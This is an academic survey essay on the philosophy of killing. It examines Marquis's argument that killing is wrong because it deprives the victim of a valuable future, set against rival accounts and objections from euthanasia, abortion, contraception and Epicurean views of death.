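# Why killing a person is wrong: the loss of conscious life and rival explanations

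## What a theory of why killing is wrong has to explain

Nearly every moral code forbids killing people, with a few exceptions. Ebert (2016), in *The Wrongness of Killing*, finds the prohibition in Exodus, the Qur'an, the Manusmṛti (a central Hindu text) and the criminal law of every country. Philosophers accept the prohibition but disagree about the reason for it. One explanation is that killing deprives the victim of the conscious life that lay ahead. Rival explanations appeal to the victim's desire to go on living, the total amount of welfare in the world, the respect that people owe one another as persons, the worth of any conscious subject, human nature, or the loss of abilities.

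No explanation of why killing is wrong has won general agreement. In 1992 the American philosopher Fred Feldman called the lack of a satisfactory one "one of the most notorious scandals of moral philosophy", a remark quoted by Ebert. McMahan (1995) wrote in *Killing and Equality* that, to his knowledge, nobody had offered an account that even begins to fit the full range of common beliefs about killing. This matters in practice because if we knew why it is wrong to kill a healthy adult, we could ask whether the same reason applies to a fetus, a patient in an irreversible coma or a pig. McMahan points out that killing may be permissible where the reason does not apply.

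### Killing and murder

A theory has to explain why killing is wrong rather than why murder is wrong, because murder is wrongful killing by definition, as Ewin argued in *What Is Wrong with Killing People?* (1972). Killing is not wrong by definition, and many killings are not murders. Ewin lists conditions under which one society or another has accepted killing somebody: that he is attacking you, that your societies are at war, that he is an outlaw, that he is in great and unrelievable pain, but also that he is your slave, belongs to another tribe, or has passed the age of 65. Some of these excuses still look sound and others look monstrous. Telling them apart requires some idea of what makes a killing wrong when no excuse applies.

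Ewin's own answer comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English social contract philosopher. People cannot live together unless they generally accept an obligation not to kill, and whoever benefits from the restraint of others owes them the same restraint. Murder is therefore a kind of injustice, like breaking a promise but with more at stake. This explains self-defence well, since an attacker has already broken the bargain. It does less well with people who have no part in the bargain. A newborn exercises no restraint and has nothing to offer in return, yet killing it seems to wrong the newborn and not just the people who are part of the bargain. Ewin raised a different problem, that killing for pleasure seems wrong even where no society exists. He answered that a person who does this is unfit to become a social being, which is a claim about the killer. But it is hard to give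 up the thought with which his article opens, that the reason must have something to do with the victim.

### Wrong as far as it goes, and wrong overall

Suppose you break a promise to meet a friend because you are driving an injured stranger to hospital. Breaking the promise is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that at least one consideration, here the promise, counts against it. It is not wrong overall, because the stranger's need outweighs the promise. The distinction goes back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who wrote of "prima facie" duties, and many authors still say "prima facie wrong". Ross himself thought the phrase unfortunate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. The promise still counts even when you are right to break it. Theories of killing are nearly always theories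 of pro tanto wrongness. They try to identify what counts against killing, and they allow that other considerations may sometimes outweigh it.

A reason against killing can also lose force without being outweighed. McMahan calls factors that cancel or reduce the normal significance of the harm done by a killing "defeaters", and his two examples are the victim's moral guilt and the victim's own request to die. Killing one innocent person to save a million might be a case of outweighing, whereas a patient's plea for death seems to remove part of the usual reason against killing them.

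A *wrong-making feature* is the property of an act that explains why it is wrong. Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, uses pain as an example. Hurting someone wantonly is wrong because it causes suffering, which is a misfortune for whoever undergoes it. Dogs also suffer, so hurting them wantonly is wrong for the same reason. Marquis looks for the feature that makes killing wrong. Any candidate must fit our intuitions about the matter, and no other natural property may provide a better explanation. The second requirement means that candidates have to be compared, and one that looks convincing alone may be rejected for one that covers more cases.

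Wrongness also comes in degrees. When McMahan writes that killing an animal is less wrong than killing a person, he means that killing an animal generally takes much less to justify. A theory of killing should correctly identify both which killings are wrong and which are more wrong than others.

Finally, what a theory can prove depends on whether it gives a sufficient or a necessary condition for killing to be wrong. A *sufficient* condition is enough by itself. Causing suffering for fun is sufficient to make an act pro tanto wrong, though other acts, such as painless theft, are wrong without it. A *necessary* condition must hold, whether or not it is enough. Being alive is necessary for being a victim of wrongful killing, but it is not sufficient, because weeds are alive. A theory that offers only a sufficient condition can show that some killings are wrong but not that any killing is permissible,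 since it might be wrong for another reason. Marquis claims only that losing a valuable future is sufficient to make killing seriously wrong. He allows that killing nursing-home residents who have no such future may be wrong for other reasons. His opponents have to prove more. To conclude that abortion is harmless because a fetus lacks some property, they have to show that no killing is seriously wrong without that property.

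### What killing does, and what people owe the victim

Ebert distinguishes theories on which killing is wrong because of its effects, above all the harm to the victim, from theories on which the act itself is wrong because the killer fails to show the respect that the victim's worth demands. Respect theorists disagree about who has that worth. Some say all persons do, where a *person* is any being, human or not, with self-consciousness and some rationality. Others say all human beings do.

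The two approaches lead to different conclusions when victims stand to lose different amounts. In one of McMahan's examples, one soldier kills a 20-year-old and another kills a 90-year-old who had only weeks or months to live. The first killing is far worse if the degree of wrongness depends on harm to the victim, but the two may be equally wrong if it depends on respect. Glover (1977) accepts both kinds of reason in *Causing Death and Saving Lives*, basing the wrongness of killing partly on the person's autonomy and partly on the value to that person of being alive.

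One of Ewin's cases is difficult for theories that explain the wrongness of killing by its effects. A man in unbearable pain lives where euthanasia is legal and has made an appointment for his doctor to end his life. Before the appointment, a stranger who knows none of this breaks in and shoots him for the joy of killing. The outcome is the one the doctor would have brought about without anyone objecting, yet Ewin counts the shooting as murder. A defender of the harm view can partly answer this by pointing out that the stranger presumably thought he was ending a life the man wanted. McMahan notes that the view must already consider expected or intended harm to condemn failed attempts at murder. Still, the respect theorist can explain the case more easily.

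An appeal to effects also leaves open whose loss counts, and some quick answers pick someone other than the victim. One is that killing is wrong because it brutalises the killer. Marquis replies that this brutalisation consists in growing used to something hideously immoral. It is bad because killing is already wrong, so it cannot explain why killing is wrong. Adding that a hardened killer is likely to kill again doesn't help, because we still need to know what is wrong with the later killings. Marquis makes a similar complaint about Immanuel Kant's view that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people cruel to each other. If animals matter no more in themselves than crabgrass, why should hardness towards them spread to human beings?

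Marquis rejects another quick answer, that killing is wrong because of the loss to friends and relatives. Killing a hermit whom nobody will miss, or someone whose friends "find it easy to make new friends", is no less wrong. Ewin had already argued that anyone who judges a killing by whether it upsets the victim's "mother or maiden aunt" misunderstands what is wrong with it.

Ewin also rejects the explanation given by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that if murder were common, it would create general insecurity and take up time that people could spend better. Ewin objects that playing tiddlywinks would also take up time. Moore conceded that his argument could not show that universal murder would be bad, because nobody had conclusively refuted the pessimist's claim that human existence is on the whole an evil. An explanation that cannot show why killing everyone would be wrong has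 probably misidentified what makes killing wrong.

Effects on other people, such as fear, grief and the loss to dependents, still add to the case against most killings, and for some victims they may be most of it. According to La Vie des idées' *The Meaning of Killing*, Glover held that killing fetuses and newborns is wrong primarily because of such "side effects", for example on the parents. The hermit example shows only that side effects cannot be the main reason killing an adult is wrong.

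### Three meanings of "conscious"

If killing is wrong because it ends a conscious life, much depends on what "conscious" means. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block calls consciousness a mongrel concept because the one word covers several different things. *Phenomenal consciousness* is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the creature that has them. Block says he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. *Access consciousness* is having information available for reasoning, speech and the deliberate control of action. *Self-consciousness*, in Block's sense, is having a concept of oneself and being able to use it to think about oneself.

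These usually occur together in an adult who is awake, so people confuse them. Block separates them with examples. In one, you are deep in conversation and at noon you suddenly realise that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On his reading, you heard and experienced the noise all along, but only at noon could you reason about it or mention it. His example of the opposite case is hypothetical. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well about what is there when an experimenter prompts them. Block imagines a patient like this who no longer needs prompting, to whom the knowledge that there is an X on the left simply occurs. The patient could use that information freely without any visual experience of the X.

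Self-consciousness is more clearly distinct from experience. Dogs tend to treat their reflections as strangers, and human babies do not usually try to wipe a painted spot off their own faces in front of a mirror until they are 18 to 24 months old. Block says we should not conclude from this that dogs feel no pain. In the ethics of killing, "self-consciousness" normally means awareness of oneself as a subject who exists over time. This requires more than passing a mirror test, so even fewer animals and infants have it.

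Authors also use the term "creature consciousness" in two ways. Shepherd and Levy, in *Consciousness and Morality*, follow the philosopher David Rosenthal in using it for, roughly, not being asleep or knocked out. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, use it for being capable of consciousness at all, and they treat sleep, coma and anaesthesia as different states of a creature that has it. A person in dreamless sleep has creature consciousness only in the second sense. It is clearer to say that the sleeper is having no experiences now but keeps the capacity for them.

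The distinctions bear on *moral status*, which a being has if others can wrong it. Shepherd and Levy both think that many people tacitly base moral status on phenomenal consciousness, but they disagree with each other. Levy holds that phenomenal consciousness gives a being an interest in pleasant experiences but is not enough to give it an interest in having a life, which requires plans for the future and therefore access consciousness. Shepherd defends the importance of experience and doubts that self-consciousness matters much on its own.

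### Testing principles against cases

To the extent that philosophers settle such disputes, they mostly use a method that John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. They start with considered judgments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as those people make when they are reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that would explain those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they have to revise one of them.

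Marquis's article tests principles about killing against particular cases. The principle that it is always pro tanto wrong to take a human life seems to forbid destroying a culture of human cancer cells, which is both human and alive, and that is absurd. If we revise the principle to speak of human *beings*, it is unclear whether an early fetus is one. If we say instead that killing is seriously wrong only when the victim is a rational agent, we cannot explain why it is wrong to kill infants. Philosophers sometimes "bite the bullet", which means they keep an attractive principle and accept its unwelcome consequence, giving up the judgment that conflicts with it.

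The method has a weakness, since people can be firmly convinced of things that are false. Ewin's example is slavery, which whole societies once thought just. This is a reason to treat judgments as revisable, and Rawls called even our firmest convictions only "provisional fixed points". It is also a reason for what the encyclopedia calls wide reflective equilibrium, in which one considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant background theories, rather than only making one's initial opinions consistent. Ebert relies only on his own intuitions, on the ground that the number of people who share a judgment is little evidence of its credibility. That is candid, but it leaves readers with different intuitions free to reject his conclusions.

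Rawls also allowed us to set aside judgments that we make with hesitation. In the case of killing, this divides the standard examples into those that can test a theory and those on which we would like a theory's help. Most people are confident that it is seriously wrong to kill any of the following:

- a healthy adult with good prospects;
- a hermit nobody will miss;
- someone in dreamless sleep, who at that moment is having no experiences;
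- a patient in a reversible coma, who cannot simply be shaken awake but will recover;
- a suicidal teenager, who does not want to live now and would later be glad to have done so;
- a newborn, who can feel pain but has no plans and no idea of itself as lasting through time.

Opinion divides, or wavers, about these:

- a late fetus, which may differ little from a newborn except in where it is;
- an early embryo, which has never had an experience but may have a whole human life ahead of it;
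- a patient who will never wake, whose body lives on with no experiences to come;
- a dying patient, who may have only weeks left, or may be in pain that nothing relieves and be asking for death;
- an animal such as a dog or a pig, which has experiences but perhaps little sense of its own future.

We can be less confident about the newborn than about the other cases on the list. Ebert points out that Michael Tooley, Peter Singer and McMahan have argued for decades that killing a newborn is less wrong than killing an adult. They reached that view by following principles that fit the adult cases well.

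## Losing the future one would have experienced

Marquis begins with a premise he expects nobody to dispute, that it is wrong to kill us, and asks why. He looks at the effect on the victim, because the effect on the killer and the grief of friends cannot explain the wrong. Killing inflicts one of the greatest losses a person can suffer, because it takes away "all the experiences, activities, projects, and enjoyments" that would have made up the rest of the victim's life. The biological change from living to dead matters only because it brings this loss. He concludes that the loss of the victim's future makes killing an adult pro tanto seriously wrong.

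The lost future includes goods that the victim does not care about yet. A student of 20 with no interest in gardening or children may care a great deal about both at 50, and killing her deprives her of both. The idea was not entirely new. Marquis names Glover's *Causing Death and Saving Lives* and the philosopher Robert Young's 1979 article "What Is So Wrong with Killing People?" as the works that influenced him most.

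Marquis offers two direct pieces of support for his account. It explains why people regard killing as one of the worst crimes, since hardly any other crime takes so much from its victim. It also fits the attitude of people who know that AIDS or cancer will soon kill them. They think their early death is very bad for them, and Marquis says this is because of the future they will miss. Cancer involves no wrongdoer, so the example of illness lets us identify the loss without first assuming that anyone has acted wrongly. But dying people also mind pain and leaving their children without a parent, so their attitude supports the account without proving it.

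Lovering (2005), in *Does a Normal Foetus Really Have a Future of Value?*, sets out the reasoning in numbered premises. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. A normal adult human being has a future of value.
2. Depriving such a person of that future imposes a misfortune on him or her.
3. Imposing a misfortune on such a person is pro tanto wrong.
4. Killing such a person deprives him or her of that future.
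5. Therefore, killing a normal adult human being is pro tanto wrong.

Followers of Epicurus reject premise 2 because they think that nothing can be bad for someone who no longer exists. Premise 3 is too strong, because someone who wins a job imposes a misfortune on the other applicants without wronging them. Marquis needs only the narrower claim that it is pro tanto seriously wrong to inflict so great a loss on someone by killing them.

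Marquis offers the loss of a valuable future as a sufficient, but not necessary, condition for a strong presumption against a killing. Di Nucci (2016), in *Analysing the Wrongness of Killing*, objects that it cannot be sufficient, because an enemy soldier or a murderous attacker usually has a valuable future, and yet killing him is sometimes permissible. The objection would succeed if Marquis were talking about what is wrong overall, but he claims only a presumption, which an attack can defeat.

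### Four consequences, and abortion

Marquis counts four consequences in his account's favour. First, it would be wrong to kill beings on another planet if they had futures like ours, so a victim need not be biologically human. Second, some animals may have futures similar enough to ours to make killing them seriously wrong. He does not say which animals, because he gives no account of what exactly makes our futures valuable. Third, euthanasia takes nothing of value from a patient who has a grave, incurable illness, faces only suffering and wants to die. Fourth, killing infants is wrong for the same reason as killing adults, since we presume that infants have valuable futures.

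The most impressive consequence of Marquis's account is that it explains why killing infants is wrong without a separate argument. Theories that protect only persons need one.

The consequence for euthanasia is less straightforward, because the patient's wish to die does not affect the size of the loss. If another patient had the same dreadful prospects but wanted to go on living, killing her would not take a valuable future from her either, yet it would plainly be wrong. Marquis can agree, since he allows that killing may be wrong for other reasons, but those reasons would then have to explain all of the wrong in her case.

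Marquis extends this account to abortion. A normal fetus has the same kind of experiences, projects and activities ahead of it as a young child. If losing such a future is enough to explain why killing a child is wrong, it is also enough to make abortion pro tanto seriously wrong. Marquis does not assume that a fetus is a person, or that a potential person has the rights of an actual one. His reasoning has the same form as his argument about wantonly hurting animals. He adds that the fetus loses at least as much as an adult would, so only a comparably grave reason could justify an abortion. The argument depends on the fetus being the same individual who would later enjoy that future, which many philosophers deny.

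### Experiences alone, or activities as well

An enjoyment is a conscious state, whereas a project is something a person does in the world, often with other people. Marquis lists both without asking whether projects matter only for the experiences they bring. In a later version, quoted in Tully's *A Defense of the Deprivation Argument*, he says that premature death deprives us of "the future goods of consciousness", yet his examples include friendships and completed projects we are proud of. He can therefore be read in two ways. On the *experience reading*, the victim loses only valuable conscious experience. On the *activity reading*, the victim also loses real achievements and relationships, whose value goes beyond how they feel.

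In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head and don't know it. Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things and not merely have the experience of doing them.

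Suppose that Ann would have spent the next 40 years writing novels and seeing her friends, while Bea would have spent them in the experience machine's tank, with experiences that matched Ann's moment for moment. If the loss consists of future experiences, killing Bea takes exactly as much from her as killing Ann takes from Ann. If it consists of future activities, Ann loses more, because Bea's novels and friends would not have been real.

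Suppose that instead of killing Ann, someone moves her into a tank while she sleeps, and her experiences continue just as they would have. On the experience reading, she has lost nothing. Most people would say that she has lost a great deal, although it is hard to separate that judgment from the wrong of deceiving her and ignoring her wishes.

Killing Bea still seems seriously wrong because she has 40 happy years ahead of her. So the loss of conscious experience seems to be enough to make a killing gravely wrong, even if Ann's case suggests that a killer normally takes more than that. Elsewhere in the 1989 article, Marquis accepts that a person can lose something without experiencing the loss, which is hard to reconcile with the experience reading. He imagines an author who thinks his own work worthless, although it has real literary merit, and says that someone who destroys it after the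 author's death "would surely victimize its author".

For ordinary victims, the choice between the readings makes little difference, because death ends both their experiences and their activities. It matters more when someone would lose only one of the two.

### How the wrong varies with the loss

If killing is wrong because of what the victim loses, it should be more wrong when the victim loses more. If every good year counts the same, a 25-year-old with 55 good years ahead loses 11 times as much as an 80-year-old with 5. A newborn with 80 good years ahead loses about 45% more than the 25-year-old, and an adult with a week to live loses almost nothing.

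Few people think it is 11 times worse to murder a 25-year-old than an 80-year-old. Dean Stretton, whom Tully answers, raised this as an objection to Marquis. In his example, the victims die at 15 and 75 and would both have lived to 90. One loses five times as many years as the other, yet Stretton thinks both have an equal right to life.

One reply comes from Marquis himself. In a 1998 article, which Wilson discusses in *Abortion, Persons, and Futures of Value*, he suggested that people treasure each day more as fewer remain, so that the values of our futures "tend toward equality". With the figures above, equality would require each year to be worth 11 times as much to the older victim as to the younger one. That is hard to believe even of people who savour their old age, and Wilson points out that many old people become depressed by failing health and may value their remaining time less.

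Tully argues instead that the kind of harm makes killing wrong, whatever its amount. Lobotomising someone twice as intelligent as you, with twice as many close relationships, would destroy more than lobotomising you but would be no worse. Likewise, Tully concludes, all killings are equally wrong because each permanently removes the possibility of any further meaningful experience. The lobotomy example is persuasive, but the reply is hard to reconcile with Marquis's own claims about the amount of loss. He explained why killing is among the worst of crimes by saying that it takes more from the victim than almost any other crime does, and he compared the size of the fetus's loss with the adult's.

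A third option is to accept that the loss varies. Kanu (2024), in *Strengthening harm-theoretic pro-life views*, accepts this because anyone forced to choose between the death of a 20-year-old and that of a 70-year-old would choose the 70-year-old's. For victims over 90, who have little left to lose, Kanu gives other reasons why killing is wrong, such as respect for the person's interest in living and the harm to the family. A defender could also say that losing five good years is bad enough to make the killing a grave wrong, even though taking 55 is worse. This reply is weaker when the victim has only days or hours left. Norcross (1990), in *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception*, notes that killing someone who was about to die anyway lacks the feature that Marquis regards as central. The common conviction that such a killing is still murder is the main reason to look for a second source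 of wrongness in respect for the victim.

### The dying patient and the severely impaired adult

The bioethicist Carson Strong raised a similar objection using two cases, a terminally ill patient and a person with a severe and permanent cognitive impairment. He thinks killing either would be seriously wrong, although neither has a future like ours.

Whether the two cases refute Marquis depends on what he is claiming. Strong (2012), in *Reply to Marquis*, distinguishes the claim that losing one's future is the essence of the wrong from the claim that this loss is sufficient to make a killing wrong. The 1989 article contains both, since Marquis writes of finding the "essence of the wrongness of killing" and also says that he needs only a sufficient condition. A single wrongful killing without that loss would refute the first claim but not the second, because something else may make that killing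 wrong. According to Strong, Marquis later stopped defending the claim about essence.

Marquis's method requires that no other property explain the wrongness of killing better than the lost future does. If he allows that some other property makes it wrong to kill the impaired adult, that property may also be present in us and could explain why killing any adult is wrong. If fetuses lack that property, the argument against abortion loses much of its support. Marquis (2011), in *Strong's objections to the future of value account*, answers that the rival accounts Strong prefers are unsatisfactory, so the dispute depends on how the theories compare.

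Di Nucci (2009), in *Abortion*, argues that if we go by dying patients' own preferences, either they have some valuable future left or killing them is not seriously wrong. Marquis came to a similar view, that a dying patient has a future of the same kind as ours, only shorter.

Di Nucci reports in *Broadening the future of value account of the wrongness of killing* that Marquis conceded Strong's point about the impaired adult, whom Di Nucci presents as a 40-year-old named John. On Marquis's *narrow reading*, a valuable future must be one that we could describe as the life of a person, and John will never have such a future. Killing him would therefore take no valuable future from him, and neither would killing the fetus he once was, so Marquis's general case against abortion would not cover fetuses with such impairments. One might add that it would not cover newborns who have them either,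 although Marquis counted the protection of infants among the merits of his account. Di Nucci prefers a *broad reading*, on which it is enough that the victim's future would consist, on balance, of experiences that he or she will value.

Marquis kept the narrow reading because it "does not even suggest that killing rabbits or mosquitoes may be wrong". Di Nucci welcomes the suggestion that killing some animals is wrong. He denies that it makes a rabbit equal to a human being, since we might still rank human experiences above animal ones in quality, as the nineteenth-century utilitarian John Stuart Mill did with pleasures. This creates a difficulty for Di Nucci, who favours the broad reading because it spares us from comparing the worth of different individuals' futures. He thinks such comparisons violate equality, but a ranking that places the rabbit's experiences below ours may well place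 John's below ours too.

The broad reading may also cover fewer creatures than it seems to. Lovering argues that valuing something involves desiring it, and that desires require concepts. On this view, a creature that merely feels warmth or pain would value nothing, so even the broad reading would exclude mosquitoes. It might also exclude some severely impaired people.

Marquis had once tried to avoid this choice, saying in the 1998 article that his argument worked whether our futures are valuable for the enjoyment in them or for the exercise of a person's higher capacities. Wilson objects that the two answers have very different consequences. If enjoyment counts, killing cows and pigs is wrong for the same reason as killing us, and so is much of farming. If higher capacities count, people with severe mental impairments lose nothing of the relevant kind when they are killed. Anyone who says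 what makes a future valuable also implies whose lives matter, and Marquis had hoped to settle abortion without entering that dispute. The broader reading, based on enjoyment, fits more of our confident judgments, provided one can accept what it implies about animals.

### Whether sperm and eggs have a future too

If abortion deprives a fetus of a future, perhaps contraception deprives sperm and eggs of one. Marquis agrees that it would be a problem for his account if it condemned contraception, but he replies that contraception has no victim. Choosing either the sperm or the egg as the victim would be arbitrary. Counting them as two separate victims would give two lost futures where there should be only one. The victim can't be the sperm and egg together either, because before conception there are hundreds of millions of sperm near one egg, and so millions of possible pairs but no actual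 pair.

Norcross answers with cases in which killing seems wrong even though nobody can pick out the victim. Two prisoners are to die by poison gas at noon. One second before noon, a computer will randomly choose which cell's air vent to close. A minute before noon, an official unplugs the computer, and both prisoners die. One of them would otherwise have lived, but there is no fact about which one. The official has still done something as bad as killing one person.

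Norcross also denies that two victims must lose two different futures. In his example, two people will both die unless they physically fuse into one, and an enemy locks the door between them. Both lose the same valuable future. A sperm and an egg could share a future in the same way.

Someone might reply that a sperm and an egg are not a single thing until they join, and that only a thing can lose a future. Norcross asks why that boundary should matter so much. A drug might act just before the cells join or just after. If using it before is innocent and using it after is nearly as bad as murder, we need a reason for the difference, and a defender of abortion could just as well put the boundary where the fetus begins to feel. Norcross, who does not oppose contraception, concludes that the loss of a valuable future is not the main thing that makes a standard killing wrong.

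His cases are less like contraception than he suggests. The prisoners and the two people behind the locked door already have lives, and the killer ends them. Part of our reaction is surely to that loss, and a sperm has nothing comparable to lose.

A better reply for Marquis is that no sperm or egg would ever have had the experiences that contraception prevents. Blackshaw defends this reply in *Contraception is not a reductio of Marquis*, responding to Tomer Chaffer's proposal that the egg is the victim. Chaffer pointed out that the egg supplies the embryo's mitochondrial DNA and can occasionally start developing without sperm. Blackshaw answers that in mammals such embryos never survive, because normal growth needs genes from both parents. More importantly, he argues, preventing an egg's fertilisation deprives it of a future like ours only if the egg and the later person would be the same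 individual. Many of Marquis's defenders accept *animalism*, the view that each of us is a human organism. On that view none of us was ever an egg, because each of us began at fertilisation, when a new organism with 46 chromosomes replaced an egg with 23.

Kanu thinks this ties the argument to a theory of identity that most philosophers reject. He proposes that the harm of death depends on the goods in the organism's future and on how closely its present structure and function are connected to that future. Kanu says that death severely harms a fertilised egg but not an unfertilised one, because only the fertilised egg has the chromosomes of the later adult. He admits that the point at which severe harm begins is hard to justify. In most respects a fertilised egg is far more like the unfertilised egg it was the day before than like an adult, and the choice of chromosomes as the measure looks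 designed to produce the answer he wants.

Di Nucci extends the problem to plans. A couple's plan to have a child may share its future with the embryo that results from it, yet abandoning the plan is nothing like killing a person. Anyone who uses Marquis's argument against early abortion therefore needs a reason to say that embryos have futures in a sense in which eggs and plans do not. Killing an adult is an easier case, because there is no doubt about who would have lived the lost years.

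### Euthanasia and the sanctity of life

Many defenders of the sanctity of human life share Marquis's conclusion about abortion but think he is badly wrong about euthanasia. *Natural Law, Sanctity of Life, and Future of Value Arguments* (Tollefsen, 2025) compares the two positions. In the version of the sanctity view that Tollefsen defends, intentionally killing a human being is always wrong, whether as capital punishment or to end a friend's suffering.

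Like Marquis, Tollefsen starts from the goods of a human life. He counts life and health as basic goods, which give us a reason to act without serving any further purpose. He argues that when we choose between options that offer different basic goods, there is no common scale on which one option is greater. Destroying one good for the sake of another could be reasonable only if the other were greater, so he concludes that killing a patient to relieve her pain is always unreasonable, however bleak her future.

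Marquis, by contrast, supposes that we can weigh the good in a patient's future against the bad and sometimes find that the bad is greater. Tollefsen is right that we often cannot make such comparisons precisely. But if no option offers a greater good than another, it does not obviously follow that choosing death is unreasonable. It might be one of several reasonable choices. Tollefsen also needs the premise that destroying a good requires a greater one in return, and someone who accepts euthanasia has little reason to grant it.

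Marquis and Tollefsen also disagree about patients in an irreversible vegetative state, who will never again be aware of anything. Marquis holds that such a patient has no future of value, so ending her life is wrong only if there is some other reason against it. Tollefsen replies that others can still benefit her, for example by curing an infection or stopping a visitor from mocking her. On the experience reading, neither act does her any good, because she will never feel the difference. But Marquis cannot dismiss the mockery example so easily, since he thinks someone can wrong a dead author by destroying his work.

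## Whether death can be a loss to the person who dies

Marquis's account, like any theory on which killing is wrong because it harms the victim, assumes that losing one's future is a misfortune. The best-known argument against this premise comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, written more than 2,000 years ago, he urged a friend to get used to the thought that "death is nothing to us". Dying can be painful, and a death can devastate the people left behind, but his claim is only that being dead is not bad for the dead person. Epicurus also assumed that nobody survives death, so anyone who believes in an afterlife can reject his conclusion.

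The letter contains two arguments. One is about awareness:

1. Something can be good or bad for a person only if she is aware of it.
2. The dead are aware of nothing.
3. So being dead is not bad for anyone.

The other is about time:

1. If death is bad for a person, there is some time at which it is bad for her.
2. Death is not bad for her while she is alive, because it has not happened yet.
3. Death is not bad for her once she is dead, because she no longer exists.
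4. So death is not bad for her at all.

### Harms that nobody feels

Thomas Nagel argued in *Death* (1970) that harm does not require awareness. If your friends betray you and mock you behind your back, that is a misfortune for you even if you never learn of it. An Epicurean might answer that you could at least have found out, whereas the dead cannot find out anything. Cyr's *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* describes a case that John Martin Fischer designed to meet this answer. In it, your friends also hire a man called White, who will do whatever it takes to keep you from finding out. You now cannot discover the betrayal, but it still seems bad for you.

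Nagel's closest parallel to death is a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. His carers meet all his remaining desires, and he doesn't mind his condition. Most people would still think that something terrible has happened to him. Nagel says that the person we pity is the intelligent adult, and that it is doubtful whether that adult still exists. Martha Nussbaum objected that the example is persuasive partly because the damaged person is still there, whereas nobody remains after death.

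Cyr answers by looking for harms that come after death. Virgil is said to have asked for the *Aeneid* to be burned when he died. If his friends had burned it, his importance in the history of literature would have been very different, and Nussbaum herself later found it plausible that such events alter the significance of a life. Epicureans can still keep the awareness premise, but they have to give up a lot to do so, since they must deny that the burning would have been bad for Virgil and say the same about the betrayal.

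### Comparing two lives

Nagel argued that if death is bad, it is bad only because of what it takes away. He thought almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling into an immediate coma, then dying 20 years later without waking. Biological survival is therefore not what we mind losing.

The *comparative account* of harm explains the loss by comparing two whole lives. *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm* (Burri, 2015) takes a version of it from Fred Feldman, in which an event is bad for you overall if your life would have contained more good without it. This avoids comparing being dead with being alive, which may make no sense if being dead has no value at all, not even zero.

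Suppose someone kills Clara painlessly at 40, and she would otherwise have lived to 80. If each good year counts as one unit, her actual life contains 40 units and the longer life would have contained 80, so the killing deprives her of 40. We don't have to say what being dead is like or give it a score. If her remaining years would have held more misery than good, the same calculation would make an early death a benefit to her. Even someone who thinks pleasure is the only good can accept this, because Clara's longer life would have contained more pleasure.

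The main objection is that too many things count as harms on this account. Kai Draper, whom Burri quotes, imagines enjoying a wonderful massage from Bjorn when he could have had an even better one from Sven. He would have had slightly more pleasure without Bjorn's massage, yet Bjorn has not harmed him. An Epicurean can say that real harm must be bad in itself or lead to something bad in itself, such as pain, and that death meets neither condition.

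Draper's example shows that being worse than the alternative is not enough to make something a harm, but it is less clear that the further requirement is pain. Bjorn gives his customer something good, and the customer never had the better massage to lose, whereas Clara's killer gives her nothing and ends a life she was already living.

Burri thinks that the two sides mean different things by "harm" and that neither can refute the other. She suggests asking a practical question instead: do we have reason to avoid our own deaths? Suppose a bungee jump would be thrilling but would kill you instantly and painlessly at the end. If death were in no way against your interests, the thrill would seem to be a good reason to jump. Burri argues that even an Epicurean should accept that we can have self-interested reasons to put off death, and that death can therefore be bad for us in one clear sense.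 That sense is enough for a theory of killing. If Clara had reason, for her own sake, to avoid dying at 40, then whoever killed her acted against her interests, whether or not we call it harm.

Sušnik (2020) suggests that Epicureans can accept the comparison and still deny that death is bad for the *person* who dies, because it may be bad only for that person's *life*. But making someone's life much worse already looks like a serious wrong to her, so the distinction may defend the Epicurean view of death without doing much to excuse killing.

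### When the victim suffers the loss

The comparative account says how much Clara loses but not when she loses it. Philosophers have given at least five answers:

- *After her death.* Ben Bradley holds that death is bad for Clara from 40 to 80, when she would have been living well. He gives her a well-being of zero in those years, which Epicureans will not grant, since she does not exist then.
- *While she is alive.* George Pitcher and Steven Luper hold that the victim is the living Clara. This gives the loss an owner, but it means that a future event makes things worse for her before it occurs.
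- *At the moment of death.* Burri objects that this answer, which she attributes to Lamont, confuses the time when someone causes a harm with the time when the victim suffers it.
- *At all times.* Feldman holds that Clara's death is bad for her eternally. Burri replies that it may always be true that the death is bad for Clara, but this does not mean that she is always suffering from it.
- *At no particular time.* John Broome says that an event can harm you just by shortening your life, without harming you at any time.

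Nagel's view is close to Broome's. He thought the person who suffers the loss must have a place in time, but the loss need not. Burri reads him as saying the loss is timeless, while Cyr reads him as saying its time is indefinite.

Broome's answer seems the best of the five, because comparisons between whole lives often have no date. Schubert died at 31 and Bach at 65, so Schubert had the shorter life, but it would be odd to ask in which year it was shorter. If Clara's death is bad for her because her life is shorter and contains less good than it otherwise would have, we should not expect that to have a date either. An Epicurean can insist that everything bad for a person must be bad for her at some time. That is true of pains, but the Epicurean needs a separate argument to show that it is true of losses.

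### The time before birth

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, added that nobody is distressed about the ages before they were born. He argued that being dead is no different from not having been born yet, so there is no reason to think that being dead is bad.

Nagel replied that death takes away time in which the person would have been alive, whereas a late birth doesn't, because anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else. Fischer's counterexample is a fertilised egg that spends years in a freezer. The person who grows from it could have been born earlier if someone had thawed the egg sooner. Nagel later came to doubt his reply.

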